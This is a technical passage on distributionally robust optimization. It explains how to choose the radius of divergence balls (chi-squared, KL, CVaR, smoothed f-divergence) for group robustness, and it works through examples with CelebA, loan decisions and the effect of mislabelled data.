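Another way to choose the set is by how poorly the current decisions would perform after a shift. In *Decision-Focused Optimal Transport*, Liu and Liu (2026) consider problems with a linear objective in which each person receives the best decision for their own circumstances. They define the divergence between an old and a new population as the smallest average regret from keeping the old decisions, over all the ways individuals could have moved from one population to the other. A ball of radius $\rho$ then contains every new population for which this average regret could be $\rho$ or less.

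Suppose that half of a lender's applicants would each bring a profit of 10 if approved and the other half a loss of 10, so the lender approves the first half. In one possible future, the profits grow to 30 and the losses to 50. In another, the profitable applicants each bring a loss of 1 and the others stay the same. The average change is 30 in the first case and 5.5 in the second, so the first is the larger shift under a Wasserstein distance. The KL divergence is infinite in both. The decision-focused divergence is 0 in the first case, because the same approvals can still be right, and 0.5 in the second. With this divergence, the lender sets the radius in units of money, and even a radius of zero includes the first shift.

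The measure is optimistic because it takes the minimum over individual movements. In the first future, the formerly profitable applicants might now lose the lender 50 each, while those it turned down would each have earned it 30. The two populations look the same as before and the divergence is still 0, but keeping the old decisions costs the lender an average of 40.

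## Choosing the radius

A trainer who uses a plain divergence ball, without restricting it to groups or simple reweightings, can adjust only the radius. The usual methods for choosing the radius give very different values, which the table shows as chi-squared radii for 1,000 training examples.

| Aim | Radius | What the worst case then bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Allow for sampling error in one model's average loss | 0.0038 | That model's expected loss on the training population, with about 95% confidence |
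| Cover a population with ten categories | 0.017 | Every model's expected loss on that population, with about 95% confidence |
| Protect every group of at least 10% | 9 | The average loss on any such group in the data |
| Protect the same groups by a common rule | 81 | The same |

The largest radius is more than 20,000 times the smallest. Most of that gap reflects the difference between allowing for sampling error and allowing for a real change in the population, but a loose inequality accounts for a factor of nine.

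### Covering the true distribution

Suppose each loan applicant belongs to one of $K$ categories, with true shares $p_k$ and observed shares $\hat p_k$. A Taylor expansion gives

$$2n\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p\,\|\,p)\;\approx\;n\sum_{k}\frac{(\hat p_k-p_k)^2}{p_k}.$$

An observed share typically differs from the true one by about $\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)/n}$, so the squared differences shrink like $1/n$, and the factor $n$ cancels that shrinkage. The right-hand side is Pearson's goodness-of-fit statistic. In large samples it follows a chi-squared distribution (distinct from the chi-squared divergence), which gives the earlier KL radius of about $8.5/n$ for ten categories.

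The approximation can give too little coverage in small samples. In September 2026, *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* compared it with the exact coverage, computed by summing the probabilities of all possible counts. With ten observations and four or five categories, the nominal 95% radius covered the truth 92% of the time. By 80 observations the error was within one percent. An alternative radius, $(\log 20+K\log(n+1))/n$, comes from a bound that holds at every sample size. It covered the truth at least 99.99% of the time but was 2.5 to 5.5 times as large as necessary.

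The calibration measures the divergence of the observed shares from the true ones, which corresponds to a Burg entropy ball around the data. Training uses the opposite direction, the divergence of $Q$ from the data, so its KL ball excludes any population containing a category that the sample missed. If a category makes up 10% of the population, ten observations miss it 35% of the time, and in those samples no finite radius makes the KL ball include the true population.

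### Guarantees for continuous data

With continuous features, such as exact incomes, the problem remains however much data is collected. The training distribution puts all its probability on $n$ points, and a continuous population gives those points a probability of zero. Any f-divergence between the two therefore takes its largest possible value, which is infinite for KL and chi-squared. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that an f-divergence ball can then contain the population distribution only if it contains every distribution. A Wasserstein ball can cover a continuous population, but with $d$ features its radius can shrink no faster than about $n^{-1/d}$. With ten features, halving the radius takes about 1,024 times as much data.

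A divergence ball with little or no chance of containing the true distribution can still provide the statistical guarantee that coverage was meant to give, because the trainer only needs to bound an expected loss. Henry Lam showed this in 2019 using empirical likelihood, a method that builds confidence intervals by reweighting the data. For example, a chi-squared radius of $3.84/n$ gives an approximate 95% confidence bound whether or not the ball contains the true distribution.

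The bound for a fixed model does not directly apply to a trained model. Training picks the model whose losses look best on the sample, so its average sample loss tends to be lower than its true expected loss, a bias known as the optimizer's curse. A bound that holds for all candidate models at once avoids this, but for small divergence balls it typically requires a limit on the complexity of the set of models.

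In 2021, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn instead chose a rate $r$ and required the probability of understating the expected loss to fall roughly like $e^{-rn}$. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, a relative-entropy (KL) ball of radius $r$ gives the lowest bound that meets this requirement. Liu and colleagues extended the result from one model to all models at once, and proved that no smaller closed convex uncertainty set meets the requirement. They also constructed a continuous example in which the guarantee fails for the KL ball even though the loss is continuous.

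To fix this, they smooth the divergence. They first let the observed distribution move by a small Wasserstein distance, which can spread each data point over its neighbourhood, and then apply the KL divergence to the moved distribution. The resulting ball can contain continuous populations and keeps the exponential guarantee for all models under minimal assumptions about the loss. Computing the worst case is no harder than for ordinary f-divergence or Wasserstein balls.

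This approach keeps the radius at $r$ as the data grow, so it is very conservative about sampling error. With $r=0.1$ and 1,000 examples, the target failure probability is on the order of $e^{-100}$. Sampling error alone gives little reason to use a large radius. None of these guarantees covers a population that changes after training.

### Protecting the smallest group

If the smallest group that matters makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, the earlier calculation gives a sufficient chi-squared radius of $1/\alpha-1$, or 9 for $\alpha=0.1$. A common rule, which Zhai and colleagues use, instead sets the radius to $(1/\alpha-1)^2$, or 81. (They write it with a factor of one half because they halve the divergence.) The rule comes from replacing the average of $f(r)$ by its largest value. Group members have a weight of $1/\alpha$ and everyone else has a weight of zero, so for $\alpha\le1/2$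 no example can contribute more than

$$f\Big(\frac1\alpha\Big)=\Big(\frac1\alpha-1\Big)^2.$$

The bound is valid but loose. It treats every example as if it had the group members' weight, so it is too large by a factor of $1/\alpha-1$.

The larger radius does not strengthen the guarantee, because the smaller ball already contains the whole CVaR set, which includes every reweighting whose weights $r$ are at most $1/\alpha$. The weights average 1, so under this cap the average of $r^2$ is at most $1/\alpha$. The divergence is the average of $r^2$ minus 1, so it is at most $1/\alpha-1$.

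| Intended group size | Smallest sufficient radius | Radius from the rule | Smallest group size fully covered by the rule's ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 10% |
| 10% | 9 | 81 | 1.2% |
| 5% | 19 | 361 | 0.28% |
| 0.85% (blond men in CelebA) | 116 | about 13,500 | 0.007% |

For blond men in CelebA, the rule would give a ball large enough to include the empirical distribution of any 13 photographs. For KL, the same shortcut would replace a radius of $\log 10=2.30$ with 14.0, which exceeds the collapse threshold for a million examples.

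The overshoot makes it much easier for noise to dominate the worst case. If 1% of the examples are mislabelled, the adversary can give them at most 31% of the weight at a radius of 9 and 91% at 81. The guarantee on the error rate also becomes uninformative for more classifiers. At a radius of 9, the worst-case error rate is 100% for every classifier that is wrong more than 10% of the time. At 81, that threshold falls to 1.2%. In the earlier example of a feature that agrees with the label 99% of the time, training gave a confidence of 69% at a radius of 9, but it gives the zero model at 81.

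### What tuning found

On CelebA, the best CVaR fraction was much larger than the smallest group's share of the training data. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images, but Zhai and colleagues got the highest worst-group accuracy from plain CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$. In a comparison with the noise filter set at 1%, the best $\alpha$ was 0.25, and accuracy fell at 0.3. The result was similar on CivilComments, where the smallest group, toxic comments that mention less common religions, makes up 0.37% of the training data and the best CVaR fraction was again 0.1.

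Batch size is one likely reason. With 400 images per batch, CVaR at $\alpha=0.0085$ would train on the three or four images with the highest losses. If 0.5% of the labels are wrong, as Zhai and colleagues conjecture, two of those images would be mislabelled. At $\alpha=0.1$ CVaR would train on 40 images, enough to include the mislabelled ones and all the blond men in the batch.

This choice gives a much weaker guarantee. For a non-negative loss, the total loss on images of blond men is at most the total over the worst tenth of the data, so their average loss can be as high as 12 times the CVaR. The method worked in practice because many images of blond men were already among the high-loss images.

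Without the filter, chi-squared did best on CelebA at a nominal $\alpha=0.25$. Zhai and colleagues set the radius by the squared rule, so this $\alpha$ gives a radius of 9, which is exactly what a 10% group requires. The best chi-squared and CVaR settings therefore protect groups of the same size, although Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference in $\alpha$ to chi-squared training being less stable.

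A larger ball sometimes works better. Duchi and Namkoong trained digit classifiers on mostly handwritten digits with a few typewritten ones. At a chi-squared radius of 100 (50 on their scale, which halves the divergence), the error on typewritten digits was generally one to two percentage points lower than with ERM, while accuracy on handwritten digits fell by at most 0.2 points. In a 120-breed dog classification task, accuracy on the breeds that ERM handled worst rose with the radius up to 10 on their scale and then declined. Neither task involved deliberately corrupted labels, so these experiments test the benefits of a large ball more than its risks.

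### Choosing without group labels

The CelebA settings depended on group labels in the validation set. Without such labels, the obvious criteria cannot identify a good radius. Comparing each model's worst-case loss at its own training radius always favours the smallest radius, because worst-case loss grows with the radius. Comparing all models at one fixed radius should favour the model trained at that radius, apart from sampling and optimisation error, so the result only reflects the trainer's choice of radius for the comparison. Average accuracy usually favours models close to ERM.

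Validation data from the training population cannot show which future populations matter, so every workable rule for choosing the radius adds an assumption about them. Duchi and Namkoong propose two rules. The first sorts the training data by outcome into five equal groups, holds out a fifth of each, and trains on the rest. It then chooses the divergence and radius with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. The second makes the choice using a small extra sample from a population known to do worse than average. In their simulations, both rules performed well on the worst subpopulation but moderately reduced average performance. The extra sample helped even when the rarest group was quite different from it. The sorting rule assumes that vulnerable people have distinctive outcomes, so it would miss a group whose outcomes look like everyone else's.

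Michel and colleagues use a rule called Minmax, which tests models against the adversaries saved during training, within a KL limit of $\log 10$. To compare two settings of the method, it pools the adversaries from both runs, so that neither model is tested only against its own adversaries. A version called Greedy-Minmax needs less storage because it keeps only the best model so far and the adversaries' weights on the validation examples.

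The table gives worst-group validation accuracy, in percent, on the film reviews with the added "so".

| Selection rule | Choosing a checkpoint | Choosing training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average accuracy | 0.0 | 31.0 |
| Minmax, no divergence limit | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Minmax with the limit | 31.3 | 35.7 |
| Greedy-Minmax with the limit | 32.2 | – |
| Group labels | 51.0 | 38.3 |

The improvement in choosing a checkpoint is large, but the differences in choosing training settings are well within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 11 to 13 points. Michel and colleagues chose the limit of $\log 10$ from preliminary experiments. Their rule therefore replaces the choice of a training radius with that of a testing radius, although the final selection also uses results from many adversaries.

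### Plotting average loss against sensitivity

Gotoh and colleagues object to fixed confidence levels because a level such as 95% depends on neither the data nor the objective. Cross-validation on average loss is also flawed because it doesn't account for robustness. They propose measuring robustness separately and showing the user the trade-off between it and average loss.

Their measure is worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which a model's worst-case loss rises as the ball starts to grow:

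$$S(\theta)=\lim_{\rho\downarrow0}\frac{R_\rho(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;x,y)]}{g(\rho)}.$$

$R_\rho$ is the worst-case loss at radius $\rho$, and $g(\rho)$ matches the rate at which $R_\rho$ first rises as $\rho$ increases from zero. For the chi-squared divergence, $g(\rho)=\sqrt\rho$ and the sensitivity is the standard deviation of the losses.

To draw the curve, the trainer fits one model at each of several radii, computes the average and standard deviation of each model's losses on held-out data, and plots one against the other. Suppose model A has an average loss of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.80, while model B has 0.35 and 0.50. In a small chi-squared ball of radius $\rho$, their worst-case losses are $0.30+0.80\sqrt\rho$ and $0.35+0.50\sqrt\rho$, so B has the lower worst-case loss once $\rho$ exceeds $(0.05/0.30)^2 \approx 0.028$.

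The square root of the radius is thus the rate at which the objective trades average loss against standard deviation. At a radius of 0.01, lowering the standard deviation by 1 improves the objective if it raises the average loss by less than 0.1. At a radius of 9, the limit is 3, as long as no weight has reached zero. A user may find this rate easier to judge than a divergence. If the curve shows that robustness raises the average loss too much, changing the problem may work better than changing the radius. In an inventory example, Gotoh and colleagues add contracts for returning unsold stock, which reduce the sensitivity directly.

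The curve has to use the surrogate loss rather than the zero-one loss. At error rate $p$, the zero-one loss has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so two classifiers with the same error rate have the same sensitivity and the plot shows no trade-off. The spread of the losses also doesn't show whether the high losses come from a neglected group or from mislabeled examples.

### What a larger radius costs in data

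A larger radius also makes the worst-case loss harder to estimate. For losses with a fixed maximum and a chi-squared radius of at least 3, Duchi and Namkoong bound the trained model's excess worst-case loss by a quantity proportional to

$$\frac{1+\rho}{\sqrt n},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and the complexity of the model class. Keeping this bound constant while the radius goes from 9 to 81 takes $(82/10)^2$, or about 67, times as many examples. Their lower bound, which applies to any method in the least favourable case, grows like $\sqrt{\rho/n}$ and implies a ninefold increase. The true cost may lie between these figures, but even the smaller one is a high price for a rule that protects no additional group the trainer had in mind.

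The lower bound comes from a loss that is usually zero and occasionally very large. If the large loss has probability at least $1/(1+\rho)$, the adversary can put all the weight on it. To estimate the worst case, the trainer has to observe events about that rare, which make up 10% of the data at a radius of 9 and 1.2% at 81.

### Checking the worst case

Whichever rule sets the radius, the adversary's weights show how concentrated the worst case has become. A standard summary is the effective sample size,

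$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2}=\frac{n}{1+D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)},$$

where $q_i$ is example $i$'s share of the weight. It equals $n$ under ERM and $m$ if $m$ examples share all the weight equally. In a chi-squared ball, a worst case on the boundary has an effective sample size of exactly $n/(1+\rho)$. In a KL ball it is at most $ne^{-\rho}$, and can be far smaller.

A second useful figure is the share of weight on the 1% of examples with the highest weights. If the worst case were a group of size $\alpha \geq 1\%$, this share would be $0.01/\alpha$, so the benchmark for a 10% group is 10%.

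Take 1,000 training examples, of which 890 are easy with a loss of 0.1, 100 belong to a minority group with a loss of 1.5, and 10 are mislabelled with a loss of 5.0. The average loss is 0.289 and the standard deviation is 0.633. At a chi-squared radius of 9, the weights are

$$r_i=1+\frac{3}{0.633}\,(\ell_i-0.289),$$

which gives 0.10 for an easy example, 6.74 for a minority example and 23.3 for a mislabelled one. None is negative, so the formula is exact. The minority's share is $100\times6.74/1{,}000$, or 67%, and the mislabelled examples, which are the top 1%, have 23%. The table adds the same calculation for other sets.

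| Set | Easy | Minority | Mislabelled (top 1%) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89% | 10% | 1% | 1,000 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0% | 90% | 10% | 100 |
| Chi-squared, $\rho=9$ | 9% | 67% | 23% | 100 |
| KL, $\rho=2.30$ | 25% | 13% | 63% | 25 |
| Chi-squared, $\rho=81$ | 0% | 9% | 91% | 12 |

At a radius of 81, the minority group has slightly less weight than under ERM, even though the rule for choosing the radius was meant to protect it. The effective sample size of 12 is a clear warning, but effective sample size alone would not distinguish CVaR from the chi-squared ball of radius 9, which gives the mislabelled examples more than twice as much weight as CVaR does. The standard deviation of the losses can also mislead, because the ten mislabelled examples account for 55% of the variance.

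The trainer should compute these figures over the whole data set, because the top 1% of a batch of 100 is a single example. If the network has fitted its training labels, held-out examples are more informative.

Neither number measures what kind of examples get the most weight, so someone has to look at them. Checking only the heaviest ones can mislead. At a radius of 9, the ten heaviest examples are all mislabelled, although the minority group has two thirds of the weight. A fairer check is to draw 100 examples with probabilities equal to their shares of the weight, allowing repeats, and have someone label them without seeing the recorded labels. About 23 of the draws would be mislabelled at a radius of 9, and about 91 at a radius of 81.
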